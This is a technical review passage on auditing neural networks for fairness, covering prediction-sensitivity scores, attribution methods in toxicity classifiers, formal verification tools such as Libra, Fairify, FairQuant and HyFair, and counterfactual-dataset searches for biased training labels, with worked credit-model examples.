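Deciding whether a coefficient is a correction requires data on outcomes. The credit network's lender might claim that the coefficient of −3 corrects for overstated incomes in the group with a = 1. An auditor could test that claim by checking whether people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups. This test can fail if the recorded outcomes are biased. Zink and colleagues also warn that using race may perpetuate disparities in other settings. Where the law forbids a lender to use the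 attribute, showing that the coefficient is a correction may not be a defence.

### Prediction sensitivity

Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, turned the coefficient into an audit score called prediction sensitivity:

sensitivity = |∂F/∂a|

where F is the model's prediction. It is 0 for applicant A and 3 for applicant B, so it inherits the problems of the coefficient. Maughan and Near acknowledge that a small change in the input can change the score greatly, that scores from different models are not comparable, and that the score ignores proxies. They trained a network on the Adult dataset, which records people's incomes and personal characteristics, and computed the same slope for every feature. The highest average belonged to "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife". They suspect that it served as a proxy for gender.

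They also proposed a monitor that flags a prediction when the sensitivity passes a threshold. In their test, discarding the flagged predictions brought the remaining predictions for men and women closer to parity. But in the credit network, the monitor would flag everyone with a = 1, including people unaffected in the flip test, and would never flag A. Closer parity between groups after discarding predictions doesn't show that the discarded predictions were unfair.

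Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, tried to make the score less dependent on a single point. Their smoothed version adds random noise to copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, but takes the largest sensitivity among the copies instead of the average, because they want the worst case near the applicant. For A, the smoothed score is 3 if the noise lifts the attribute above 0.5 in any copy, and 0 otherwise. With 20 copies, the score is 3 in about 97% of runs if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but in only 37% if it is 0.25. The smoothed score can detect the effect on A, but a score of 3 is twice the change measured by the flip test.

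Neither version covers proxies. To include them, Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, train a second network, the protected-status model, to predict group membership from the applicant's features. Its gradient measures how strongly each feature indicates membership, and the audited model's gradient measures how strongly each feature moves the prediction. A feature should raise concern if it does both, so the new score multiplies the two slopes for each feature and adds up the results:

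PS(x) = Σ |∂G/∂xi| × |∂F/∂xi|

where G is the protected-status model. This sum is the dot product of the two gradients, with all their entries made positive.

Suppose G has slopes of −0.2 for income and 0.8 for the attribute. For the reduced credit network, "score = x", the new measure is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The 2020 version would be 0, so the new measure captures the use of income as a proxy. For the formula that corrects understated incomes, "score = x + 0.4a", the new measure is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. The fairer model looks worse because taking absolute values prevents one feature's effect from cancelling another's.

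The score also depends on units. If the lender measures income in units half as large, both slopes halve and income's contribution falls to a quarter of what it was.

Maughan and colleagues expect some false alarms, because the protected-status model may learn non-causal associations. They argue that the score will catch every violation if this model captures the associations correctly and both gradients are smooth. ReLU networks can have gradients that are not smooth. If the protected-status model relies only on a, which identifies the group perfectly, applicant A's score is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.

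The score can also be lower when the model is certain of someone's group. If a model ends in a sigmoid, its slopes are proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of membership. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so, other things being equal, someone whose group is obvious to the model gets about 1/25 of the score of someone whose group is unclear.

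### How well the score finds unfair predictions

Testing an audit score requires a list of unfair predictions, and no such list exists for real data. As a substitute, Ngong and colleagues trained one model normally and another with a technique that discourages dependence on the protected attribute. They labelled a prediction unfair when the two models disagreed on it, which they call a crude approximation.

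Ngong and colleagues used the Adult and COMPAS data. On both, average sensitivity was higher for the predictions labelled unfair, but on COMPAS the distributions for fair and unfair predictions looked fairly similar. Smoothing made little difference. The score separated fair predictions from unfair ones with only modest accuracy, and they warn against using it to make automatic decisions.

Maughan and colleagues built their comparison model differently. They added a copy of every person to the training data, with the other value of the protected attribute and the same label. They then calculated the AUC, here the chance that the score is higher for a random prediction on which the models disagree than for one on which they agree. Guessing would give 50%. These are averages over 30 trials:

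| Dataset and attribute | After 10 passes through the training data | After 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 57.4% | 69.8% |
| Adult, race | 57.5% | 66.7% |
| COMPAS, sex | 77.7% | 76.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 79.2% | 74.8% |

The score did much better on simulated data, where Maughan and colleagues controlled how gender related to the outcome. They point out that their comparison model for the real data may itself be unfair, because copying people's records and changing only the attribute leaves every proxy in place. Some of the score's apparent errors could therefore be correct. The method also requires the audited model's weights, so journalists and other outsiders can't use it without the lender's help.

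These results may have another explanation. Two models tend to disagree about borderline cases, which lie near a probability of 0.5, where a sigmoid output is steepest. The score would tend to be higher for these cases even if it contained no information about fairness. Comparing the score with a simple measure of the model's uncertainty would show how much information it adds to that measure.

Krishna and colleagues extended the score to text and compared it with human judgement. Their formula is

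P = wᵀJv

where J contains the absolute slope of every class probability with respect to every input feature, w holds the weights of the classes and v the weights of the features. Each set of weights adds up to 1. Putting all of v's weight on the protected attribute gives a version of the 2020 score. Taking v from a protected-status model gives a version of the 2022 score, and rescaling the weights removes the penalty for certainty about someone's group.

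Their proof that P is zero when the model satisfies statistical parity (another name for demographic parity) assumes that the output stays the same when the attribute changes and everything else is fixed. Under that condition, the model doesn't use the attribute directly, but approval rates can still differ between groups. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the condition holds, as applicant A shows.

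For the human comparison, they trained one classifier to predict occupations from biographies and another to detect toxic comments. Crowd workers judged whether 900 predictions from each looked biased, with at least three people per prediction. The table gives the correlation between each score and these judgements. The word-swap baseline replaces words such as "she" with "he" and measures how much the prediction changes.

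| Score | Biographies | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every word | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Word swap | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| Weight on a list of gendered words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| Weights from the protected-status model | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| The same, multiplied by the word embeddings | 0.441 | 0.374 |

The protected-status model helped because it also gave weight to words that were associated with gender only in these datasets, such as "architecture". But when Krishna and colleagues removed half of the women's examples from its training data, the correlation for biographies fell to 0.259, below the word swap's. They recommend using a list of gendered words when a strong protected-status model isn't available, and using the score only to compare models with the same inputs and outputs.

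These correlations are evidence about what looks unfair to people, not about what a model depends on. The workers saw a text and a prediction, but not what the model would have predicted for a person of another gender. Also, all 900 predictions in each set were mistakes. The word swap measures dependence on gendered words directly, so its lower correlation is no reason for an auditor to abandon it.

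### Following a feature through the hidden units

Prediction sensitivity compares the inputs with the final output and ignores the layers between. Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Composition Propagation for Explainable Neural Reasoning*, instead give every hidden unit a list of shares, one for each input feature. An input unit consists entirely of its own feature. For each later unit, the method calculates

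raw share of a feature = Σ (weight from earlier unit) × (the feature's share in that unit) × |that unit's output|

and then divides by the sum of the absolute shares, so that their sizes add up to 1. A negative share means that the feature pushes the unit down.

For applicant B, income accounts for all of the first hidden unit's output of 1, and the protected attribute accounts for all of the second's output of 0.5. The output weights are 1 and −3, so the raw shares are 1 for income and −1.5 for the attribute, and the final shares are 0.4 and −0.6. For applicant A, the attribute's value is 0, so the second unit's raw shares are all zero, and normalizing them would mean dividing zero by zero. Setting those shares to zero gives A's attribute a final share of 0, the same misleading value as the coefficient.

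Grau and colleagues tested the method on the German loan data, using as the known answer earlier studies' finding that the dataset favours older applicants and men. Among applicants predicted to be good risks, the correlation between age and its share in the "good" output ranged from 0.66 to 0.95, depending on the activation function. Among predicted bad risks, the correlation between age and its share in the "bad" output ranged from −0.83 to −0.95.

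These correlations would likely be high in any network that used age in a consistent direction, because the method multiplies each coefficient by the value of its input, so the size of age's share tends to grow with age. The signs do show that the networks counted age in an applicant's favour.

Grau and colleagues predicted each applicant's class from the gender shares alone and compared the predictions with the network's decisions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was between 0.38 and 0.49 for three activation functions. It was only 0.09 for the sigmoid, because the predictions from gender shares put every man in the good class and every woman in the bad one, while the network also used other features.

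Layer-wise relevance propagation (a method that passes the output backwards through the network) and SHAP also gave gender more importance than age. This agreement mildly supports the ranking, but the experiment did not independently measure how much the trained networks used either feature. The shares also leave out the network's bias terms, so Grau and colleagues advise keeping these small during training, but a lender's finished model may have large ones.

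### Attributions in hate-speech detection

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used such a measure in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They studied four language models that classify online comments as toxic or not, focusing on words that identify race, gender or religion. For each comment, they ran a text version of the flip test, swapping the identity words for those of other groups and recording the change in the probability of the predicted class. They then compared this change with the attribution on the identity words, computed with 14 variants of common attribution methods.

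Several variants were good at finding the predictions that the swap changed most. Occlusion worked best for BERT. For the newer Qwen3-4B, the best methods scored each word by the length of the vector of attributions on its embedding. Taking the mean of those attributions instead worked much worse, probably because positive and negative entries cancel.

Wang and colleagues flagged the half of Qwen3's predictions with the largest gradient-based attributions on identity words. Swapping those words changed the flagged predictions by an average of 5.02 percentage points and the others by 0.09. Asking the model to judge its own predictions was far less useful, because it labeled only 86 of 4,000 as biased, and those were less sensitive to the swap than the rest.

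The attributions did worse than random ranking at choosing the single fairest model from a set of candidates. Wang and colleagues ranked the models by their average attribution on identity words in one set of comments, then checked the ranking against the swap test on another set. No attribution method consistently did as well as simply running the swap test on the first set. Techniques for reducing bias may change the size of the attributions as well as the model's behaviour, which fits Maughan and Near's warning against comparing sensitivities between models.

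In training, however, the attributions were helpful. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the usual objective:

total loss = classification loss + α × average attribution on identity words

A larger α penalizes the model more for relying on those words. The penalty consistently reduced the differences between groups in how often the model missed toxic comments, often with little loss of accuracy. Other fairness measures improved for some types of bias but not all. Wang and colleagues chose α separately for each fairness measure, so the results don't show that a single model can improve all of them at once.

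These findings are encouraging for direct use, but they cover only explicit identity words. A model that treats a group's dialect as toxic could pass every test in the study. An auditor who can swap the identity words also gets a more direct answer from the swap than from the attribution.

Training against an attribution could also leave a model biased but make the bias harder to detect with that attribution. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test on BERT models trained with the penalty. Occlusion and most of the length-based methods still identified the biased predictions. Attention-based attributions became much less reliable, especially when the penalty had also used attention. An auditor therefore needs to know which attributions the developer used in training.

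## Proving fairness across all activation patterns

In the credit network, the flip test changes the decision only for incomes above 0 and up to 1.5. Two cases prove this for every applicant. If income x is 0 or less, neither version of the applicant scores above 0, so the lender refuses both. If x is above 0, the scores are x and x − 1.5, and the decisions differ only when x is at most 1.5.

Verification tools extend this argument to larger networks. They divide the possible inputs into parts where many hidden units are always on or always off, then check in each part whether changing the protected attribute can change the decision. For each part, the tool proves that it can't, finds a pair of inputs for which it does (a counterexample), or runs out of time. Researchers usually call the property individual fairness, which means that two inputs that differ only in protected attributes must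 receive the same decision.

### Patterns that fix only some units

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) introduced a tool called Libra for this purpose. An earlier method with comparable guarantees for other fairness criteria had scaled only to networks with two hidden units.

"Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks" explains Libra with a network that has two inputs, the requested loan amount and the applicant's age, each scaled from 0 to 1. The network has two hidden layers of two units each. The auditor wants to know whether age can change the decision.

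The simplest method works backwards from the two decisions to find all the inputs that lead to approval and all those that lead to refusal. It then ignores age and looks for loan amounts that appear in both sets. Suppose the network refuses only people over 60 who ask for more than 10,000. When age is ignored, refusals cover amounts above 10,000 and approvals cover all amounts. The two sets overlap above 10,000, so age affects the decision for those amounts. This method is exact, but it has to follow every activation pattern. Four hidden units have 16 patterns, and 40 units have over a trillion.

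Libra reduces the work with abstract activation patterns, which fix the state of some units and leave the rest open. A forward pre-analysis finds these patterns. It starts with a box containing all possible inputs and calculates the range of values that each unit can receive. A unit is always on if its whole range is positive, and always off if its whole range is negative. What happens next depends on the box:

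- If only one decision is possible anywhere in the box, the box is fair and needs no further work.
- If at most U units are still undecided, the box goes to the backward analysis.
- Otherwise, Libra halves the box along a feature other than age and tries again. It sets the box aside if this would make a side shorter than L.

The user chooses U and L. Libra never splits age, so every box contains people of all ages and separate processors can check the boxes independently.

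In the example, U is 2 and L is 0.25. All four units are undecided in the full box, so Libra splits it at an amount of 0.5. In the lower half, three units are always on, which is enough to stop splitting. The upper half needs another split, at 0.75. Two units are always on for amounts from 0.5 to 0.75, which is also enough. No unit is fixed from 0.75 to 1, but that box is too small to split again.

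The two units fixed in the middle box are also on in the lower half, so one backward analysis can handle both boxes, following four patterns instead of 16. It uses linear inequalities to describe exactly which inputs lead to each decision, then ignores age and looks for an overlap, as the simple method does. The overlap runs from 0.54 to 0.75. So Libra has proved the network fair for 54% of the input space, found age bias in 21%, and reached no conclusion about the remaining 25%.

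Urban and colleagues report coverage as the share of inputs analysed, which is 75% here. A network can have 100% coverage and still be unfair.

### How far Libra scales

The table shows the highest coverage that Urban and colleagues achieved for networks trained on the Adult census data, using 12 processor cores and a limit of 13 hours:

| Hidden units | Hidden layers | Share of inputs analysed | Time |
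|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 56 minutes |
| 12 | 4 | 99.1% | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| 20 | 4 | 89.3% | Over 13 hours |
| 40 | 4 | 37.2% | 11 hours 32 minutes |
| 45 | 9 | 49.6% | 3 hours 23 minutes |

Larger networks are manageable if the auditor limits the audit to a narrow group. For a network with 1,280 hidden units, Libra analysed over 99.9% of the inputs for white, single, blue-collar workers in private employment aged up to 53.5. This took about seven minutes, and the forward pass settled every box it covered because each box allowed only one prediction. However, the group makes up only 0.009% of the input space. When the audit covered everyone up to that age, Libra timed out without a result.

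Urban and colleagues also tested whether Libra could find bias they had planted. They made one version of the German credit data in which records that differed only in age always had the same label. In a second version, they gave bad credit ratings to randomly chosen people aged 60 or over who had asked for more than €1,000. For loans above that amount, networks trained on the second version had age bias in a median of 23.4% of the input space, compared with 6.7% for networks trained on the first.

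The networks behind the 6.7% figure were trained on data without any direct age discrimination, but their decisions still depended on age for some inputs. An auditor therefore can't certify that a network is fair by checking its training data.

### Fairify and FairQuant

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses a general-purpose logic solver to look for counterexamples to fairness. It first divides the inputs into boxes and, for each box, removes the hidden units that are always off. The solver then uses two copies of the smaller network to search for a pair of inputs that have the same permitted features but different protected attributes and receive different decisions. If no such pair exists, the network is fair on that box.

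When the solver runs out of time, Fairify also removes units that were off throughout a simulation and have small values. This can change the network's behaviour, so the resulting proof applies only to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers could deploy that network instead.

Fairify was tested on 25 networks with up to 318 units. Without pruning, the solver settled only one of them in 30 hours. Fairify settled 19 in 30 minutes each, all by finding a violation. It proved no complete network fair, but it did prove fairness in many individual boxes. For one German credit network, 199 of 201 boxes were fair and the other two contained violations.

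*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) replaced the solver with a faster method that calculates the range of possible outputs in a box separately for each group. In the paper's example, a hiring network uses gender, an interview score from 1 to 5 and years of experience from 0 to 5. For interview scores of 4 and 5, women's outputs lie between 1.49 and 2.65 and men's between 1.0 and 2.36. Both ranges are above the threshold of 0, so the network accepts everyone in this box regardless of gender. The box contains 12 of the 30 possible combinations of interview score and experience, so FairQuant certifies 40% of the input space.

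If the ranges don't establish whether the network is fair within the box, FairQuant splits the box along the feature with the largest product of slope and width. Local slopes can't prove fairness themselves, but they are useful for choosing this feature because a poor choice only slows the search.

The computed ranges can be much too wide when the calculation treats units as independent. For example, if two units both output x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the calculation gives a range from −1 to 1. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as the usual reason such bounds are conservative. The proofs remain valid, but some fair boxes stay undecided until the tool splits them further.

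Kim and colleagues compared the two tools on 32 networks. These are five of the results:

| Training data | Inputs | Hidden units | Proved fair by Fairify | Proved fair by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 | 3.0% | 58.4% | 7 seconds |
| Adult census | 13 | 128 | 0% | 19.1% | 4 minutes |
| Adult census | 13 | 200 | 0% | 24.8% | 8 minutes |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 300 | 3.7% | 87.0% | 71 seconds |
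| COMPAS | 6 | 10,000 | 0% | 97.6% | 101 seconds |

FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks. It is clearly the faster tool, but its result on the network with 10,000 hidden units is less impressive than it looks because that network has only six inputs. On the German credit network, which has nine hidden units and 20 inputs, FairQuant left 41.6% of the input space undecided. It stops splitting a box when it finds a counterexample after a set number of splits, so an undecided box may still be mostly fair.

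General-purpose verifiers have kept improving. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the leading approach as branch and bound. This method splits the inputs or fixes an undecided unit as on or off, calculates bounds for each part, and repeats until it settles every part or finds a counterexample. Most of these tools check whether small changes to one input leave its class unchanged, which is a different property from fairness. Kim and colleagues found a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, ineffective for certifying fairness when they ran it on a network that joined two copies of the model.

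### HyFair and clusters of discrimination

A counterexample shows that two versions of a person receive different decisions, but not how much the outcome could vary across all protected groups. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) measure this variation in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* with a tool named HyFair. They try the possible values of a person's protected attributes, holding the other features fixed, and count the clusters of predicted probabilities, using a threshold of 0.05. For example, probabilities of 0.12, 0.14, 0.48 and 0.91 would form three clusters.

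HyFair starts with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden unit's input is written as p − n, where p and n are non-negative and a 0-or-1 variable forces at least one of them to be zero. The unit's output is then p. Setting the 0-or-1 variables fixes the activation pattern, and the rest of the problem is linear. The solver searches for the largest difference between the outputs of two copies of the network that receive different protected values. If it proves that the difference can't exceed 0.05, the network is fair by this definition. Otherwise, a random search starts from the counterexample to look for people with more clusters.

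HyFair found more violations than Fairify in 17 of 20 networks trained on the census and bank data. In one census network, HyFair found an average of 23.2 violations, the first after half a second, while Fairify found an average of 1.4 and took over a minute to find its first. The longer random search reached averages of 16.5 to 20 clusters in the census networks. These extremes were rare, and in one network only about four of 2,245 violations reached the maximum of 19 clusters.

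The certificates are less convincing, because Fairify found violations in two bank networks, BM4 and BM7, that Akash and colleagues report certifying as fair in the same comparison. For BM7, these violations had about five clusters at most, so a difference too small to pass the 0.05 threshold is unlikely to explain the conflict. A property can't have both a valid proof and a valid counterexample. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their certification depends on the time limit and the starting point, which suggests that the solver may have failed to find a violation.

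Akash and colleagues also compared HyFair's explanations with LIME's. HyFair samples 5,000 inputs near a severe violation and fits a decision tree that separates the 5% with the most clusters from the rest. One resulting rule covers people who work between 39 and 64 hours a week, are not married to a civilian spouse, have capital gains of at most 11,000, and meet conditions on employer and country. To adapt LIME, they explained each version of the person separately and kept the features the explanations shared.

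They then changed the features named in each explanation and measured how far the number of clusters fell. They report a larger fall for HyFair in 14 of 18 networks, but one LIME entry records a fall from 8 clusters to 3 as 2 instead of 5. Correcting it leaves HyFair ahead in 13 networks, three of them by only 0.1. HyFair's rules usually covered many more inputs, but LIME is designed to explain one prediction at a time. The comparison supports using a tree to describe a group of violations, but it is weak evidence against using LIME to explain single predictions.

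### What a proof can miss

The percentages above are shares of the possible inputs, not of real people. Suppose incomes in the credit network can range from −2 to 3, and violations occur between 0 and 1.5. The network is then fair for 70% of the input space. But if 60% of applicants have incomes between 0 and 1.5, it is fair for only 40% of applicants. Urban et al. and Kim et al. both explain how to weight the result by a population distribution, but the auditor has to know that distribution.

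Many possible inputs also don't correspond to any real person. The German credit data has 1,000 records, while the input space that Kim and colleagues searched contains over 435 trillion combinations. One of Fairify's counterexamples involves two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. A lender could reasonably dismiss such a case, but not a violation in a part of the input space where it has customers. Akash and colleagues exclude some impossible combinations, such as a woman recorded as a husband, but acknowledge that others may remain.

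The definition of fairness can matter even more. Fairify offers a relaxed version in which the two people may also differ slightly in other features, such as by five years in age. A model can violate this version even if it ignores the protected attribute. Suppose a lender approves everyone with an income x above 0, regardless of their protected attribute a. An applicant with x = 0.01 and a = 0 gets a loan, and one with x = −0.01 and a = 1 does not, which violates the relaxed definition. Almost any model with a cutoff on a continuous feature would have such a pair.

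Under the strict definition, a network that doesn't receive the sensitive attribute passes automatically, even if income acts as a proxy for it. Urban and colleagues let the auditor treat a proxy such as a ZIP code as sensitive, and Libra then finds every loan amount for which the ZIP code can change the decision. This works for features the lender has no good reason to use, but not for income, because any sensible lender considers income and would fail the test. The strict definition also rejects a model that uses the sensitive attribute to correct a measurement error.

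*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out that a proof does not repair the network. Akash and colleagues used their rules to block the affected queries, which usually reduced the number of violations they could find, but blocking a query leaves that applicant without a decision. Retraining on the violations often increased the maximum number of clusters.

### Turning a counterexample into an explanation

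A solver may return a counterexample as only two rows of numbers with different decisions. Local linear models can show why the decisions differ. For the credit network, suppose the counterexample is an applicant with income x = 1 who is approved when a = 0 and refused when a = 1. The exact formulas are "score = x" for a = 0 and "score = x − 1.5" for a = 1, and both hold for every positive income. The income coefficient is 1 in each, so income affects the score equally in both groups, but the network subtracts a fixed penalty of 1.5 when a = 1.

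The formulas and the approval threshold together also identify everyone else with the same problem. In a larger network, the auditor would also have to include the inequalities that define the two linear regions. The group may be very small if the regions are small. HyFair's trees can describe larger groups, but they rely on sampling, so the auditor would still need to check whether everyone they cover is affected.

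## Tracing a prediction to biased training labels

Flip tests and fairness proofs check a trained network but not its training data, which may record unfair decisions by loan officers. If officers refused qualified applicants with a = 1, those refusals become labels that the network is trained to reproduce. The network can learn to reproduce them through a proxy for a, such as income, and still pass a flip test.

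### From features to training examples

Feature attribution scores the parts of one input, while data attribution scores training examples by how much a prediction would change if someone altered or removed them before training. Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of removing an example directly, by training again without it and comparing the predictions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that this usually takes too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect.

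In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a given prediction. They suggest that a person could contest the prediction by showing that those examples are mislabeled or irrelevant.

In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) change labels instead of removing examples. A counterfactual dataset is a copy of the training set with up to m labels changed, chosen so that a network trained on it in the same way gives a different prediction for a particular person. The auditor sets m to the number of labels that might be biased. Trying every possibility is impractical because there are about 2.7 × 10^33 ways to choose 10 labels out of 10,000, and each one requires training a new network.

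Two filters narrow the search. The first selects the people to examine, for example those whose prediction stays the same in a flip test. The second selects the training labels that the search may change, for example those of people who share the examined person's protected attribute and outcome. For a woman whom the network refuses, these would be the labels of women who were refused in the past.

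### Ranking labels with a linear regression

To decide which labels to change first, Kim and colleagues use a surrogate model, an ordinary linear regression fitted to the training data. If X has one row of features per training example and y lists the labels, the best-fitting coefficients are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The regression's score for a person with features x is therefore

score = zy = Σ zi yi, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

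Each weight zi is the amount by which the score changes when label i rises by one. The method ranks the labels by the absolute size of their weights. (In practice it uses ridge regression, which adds a small term to keep the calculation stable.)

Suppose three past applicants have incomes of 2, −1 and −2, and the lender approved only the second. Approvals are labeled 1 and refusals −1. With a single feature and no intercept, each past label's weight is the new applicant's income times the past applicant's income, divided by the sum of the squared past incomes, which is 9. For a new applicant with an income of 1, the weights are 2/9, −1/9 and −2/9. The score is −2/9 − 1/9 + 2/9 = −1/9, so the applicant is refused. Changing the first label to approval raises the score to 3/9. The third label's weight is the same size but negative, so changing that label to approval instead lowers the score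 to −5/9.

Kim and colleagues' ranking, as they describe it, can therefore put a useless change at the top. They took the formula from *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), which they cite for a proof that the ranking is optimal for linear regression. But that paper's algorithm also uses the sign of each weight and the direction in which each label may change, so it would avoid the third label here.

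A larger problem is that the weights contain no information about the network. They depend only on the features of the training examples and the new applicant, so two lenders with the same data and different networks would get the same ranking. Kim and colleagues argue that the ranking still works because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. But the network is piecewise linear in its input, and the ranking is about how the output responds to the training labels, a relationship that training makes nonlinear. The regression gives a reasonable guess about which labels matter, but checking that guess requires retraining the network.

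### Comparing activation patterns

The second ranking does use the network. It compares the new applicant's activation pattern with that of each training example:

similarity = 1 − (number of hidden units in different states) / (number of hidden units)

The fraction is the normalised Hamming distance, the share of positions at which two lists differ. Kim and colleagues give the last hidden layer full weight and halve the weight with each earlier layer.

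For example, suppose a network has two hidden layers of two units each. The new applicant's pattern is on/off in the first layer and on/on in the second. Past applicant A has on/on in both layers, and past applicant B has on/off in both. Each differs from the new applicant in one unit out of four, so the unweighted similarity is 0.75 for both. With the weights, each match in the first layer counts 0.5 and each match in the second counts 1, for a possible total of 3. A then scores 2.5/3 = 0.83 and B scores 2/3 = 0.67, because B's mismatch is closer to the output.

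The rationale is that people with similar activation patterns probably have similar local linear models, so their labels should matter to each other's predictions. Identical patterns guarantee identical local linear models, but similar patterns can have very different ones. Suppose the credit network's second hidden unit were one of 64, and two applicants differed only in whether that unit was active. Their unweighted similarity would be 0.98, yet the coefficient on the protected attribute would be 0 for one and −3 for the other. When a unit switches on, the change in the coefficients depends on the weights into and out of it, which the similarity score does not include. The method never calculates the local linear models, although the masked weights would give them exactly.

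The method normalises the two scores and ranks the permitted labels by their average. It changes the top label, trains a new network and checks whether the prediction for the person has changed. If it hasn't, the method repeats this with the top two labels, then the top three, up to a maximum of m labels.

### Results on seven datasets

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,113 people from seven datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 4 to 32 units. They compared it with changing randomly chosen labels and with changing the labels of the training examples closest to the person in straight-line distance. For the three smallest datasets, they allowed one changed label and tried every permitted label to find all the cases. For the other four, they allowed changes to 0.1% of the labels (4 to 28 labels) and gave each method ten attempts at each number of changes.

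| Dataset | People tested | Existing cases | Found by the method | Random choice | Closest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Student | 121 | 24 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| German credit | 182 | 38 | 38 | 17 | 15 |
| COMPAS | 200 | Unknown | 27 | 10 | 5 |
| Credit default | 200 | Unknown | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Bank marketing | 200 | Unknown | 24 | 9 | 11 |
| Adult census | 200 | Unknown | 44 | 15 | 15 |

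On the four larger datasets, the method found a counterfactual dataset for 9% to 22% of people, compared with 2.5% to 7.5% for the baselines. These are lower bounds, because the search missed an unknown number of cases. For 38 of the people tested on the German data (21%), changing one of the 600 training labels was enough to alter the prediction. The method found such a label on its first attempt for 20 of them, while random choice did so for 4 and choosing the closest example for none.

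An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, shows how much each ranking contributed on the three small datasets. The regression alone found 59 of the 65 existing cases, activation similarity alone found 50, and the combination found 61. Adding activation similarity to the regression therefore raised the total by only two cases, though it sometimes made the search faster. On the German data, for example, the combination found 12 further cases on its second attempt, compared with 7 for the regression alone. Activation similarity was much better than straight-line distance, which found 28 cases, so activation patterns carry information about which labels matter. Kim and colleagues did not run the ablation on the larger datasets, where the networks had more data to learn from and the regression might be a poorer guide.

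The search took an average of 0.35 seconds per person on the salary data and a little over three minutes on the Adult data. Retraining took nearly all of that time.

### The comparison with influence functions

The best-known way to estimate the effect of a training example is the influence function. It calculates how the loss on a new input x would change if training example j counted slightly more during training:

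influence of j = −g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(xj)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula estimates how the extra emphasis on example j would move the weights, then how that movement would change the loss on x. To estimate the effect of changing a label, one replaces g(xj) with the gradient for the new label minus the gradient for the old one.

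Kim and colleagues tried four versions of influence functions but left out the results because the calculations took too long. On the student data, a single test case took about two hours with the explicit formula, three hours with conjugate gradients, 70 hours with LiSSA and just under an hour with Arnoldi iteration. The last three avoid computing the inverse of H directly. Kim and colleagues say influence functions are less effective than their own method, but give no success rates to support this.

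These times look too long for such a small problem. The student network has 36 inputs, two layers of 32 units and about 2,300 weights. Its Hessian has about five million entries, and an ordinary computer can invert a matrix of that size in seconds. Kim and colleagues used a software library that Deng, Li and colleagues had tested in *dattri* (2024) on a network with about 110,000 weights. There, with 5,000 training images and 500 test images, conjugate gradients took 611 seconds, LiSSA 499 and Arnoldi 456. Kim and colleagues' longer times probably come from how they set up or ran the software. Scale is also no longer a general obstacle, since Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran approximate influence functions in *dattri-LLM* (2026) on language models with up to 110 billion parameters.

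A better reason to doubt influence functions is their accuracy. Deng and colleagues found that they predicted the results of leave-one-out retraining well for logistic regression, but that no method they tested did so for a small neural network. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), Bae and colleagues showed that practical influence calculations can track a different quantity from the result of actually retraining the model. Newer methods that follow the whole course of training do better. When Liu and colleagues tested one on the language model GPT-2, its predictions had a correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects of removing training texts. It is still unknown how any of these methods would compare with the ranking of Kim and colleagues on lending data.

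For simpler models, influence functions are already practical. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) applied them to logistic regression on 21,120 loan records, which took 64 milliseconds per person. For 61% of people, the algorithm returned a set of training labels to change, and retraining with those changes flipped the prediction in 80% of those cases.

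### Whether the changed labels were biased

A counterfactual dataset is weaker evidence of unfairness than Kim and colleagues suggest when they present it as a counterexample to the claim that training and prediction were fair. A successful search shows that the prediction depends on a few labels, but the method doesn't check whether those labels are wrong, and predictions depend on correct labels too. In one COMPAS case, the method changed the labels of two people. One matched the person being tested on every feature, and the other had only two fewer prior offences. Any model that learns from data should respond to the labels of such close matches, whether or not those labels are biased.

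The auditor chooses in advance the filter that restricts the search to suspect labels, so the filter does not supply the missing evidence. Meyer and colleagues call this choice a normative judgement. In their example of a salary dataset affected by discrimination, an analyst could assume either that women's salaries are up to $10,000 too low or that men's are up to $10,000 too high. The two assumptions allow different changes and can lead to different conclusions about whose predictions are unreliable. Kim and colleagues likewise leave the choice of filters to experts in the social sciences.

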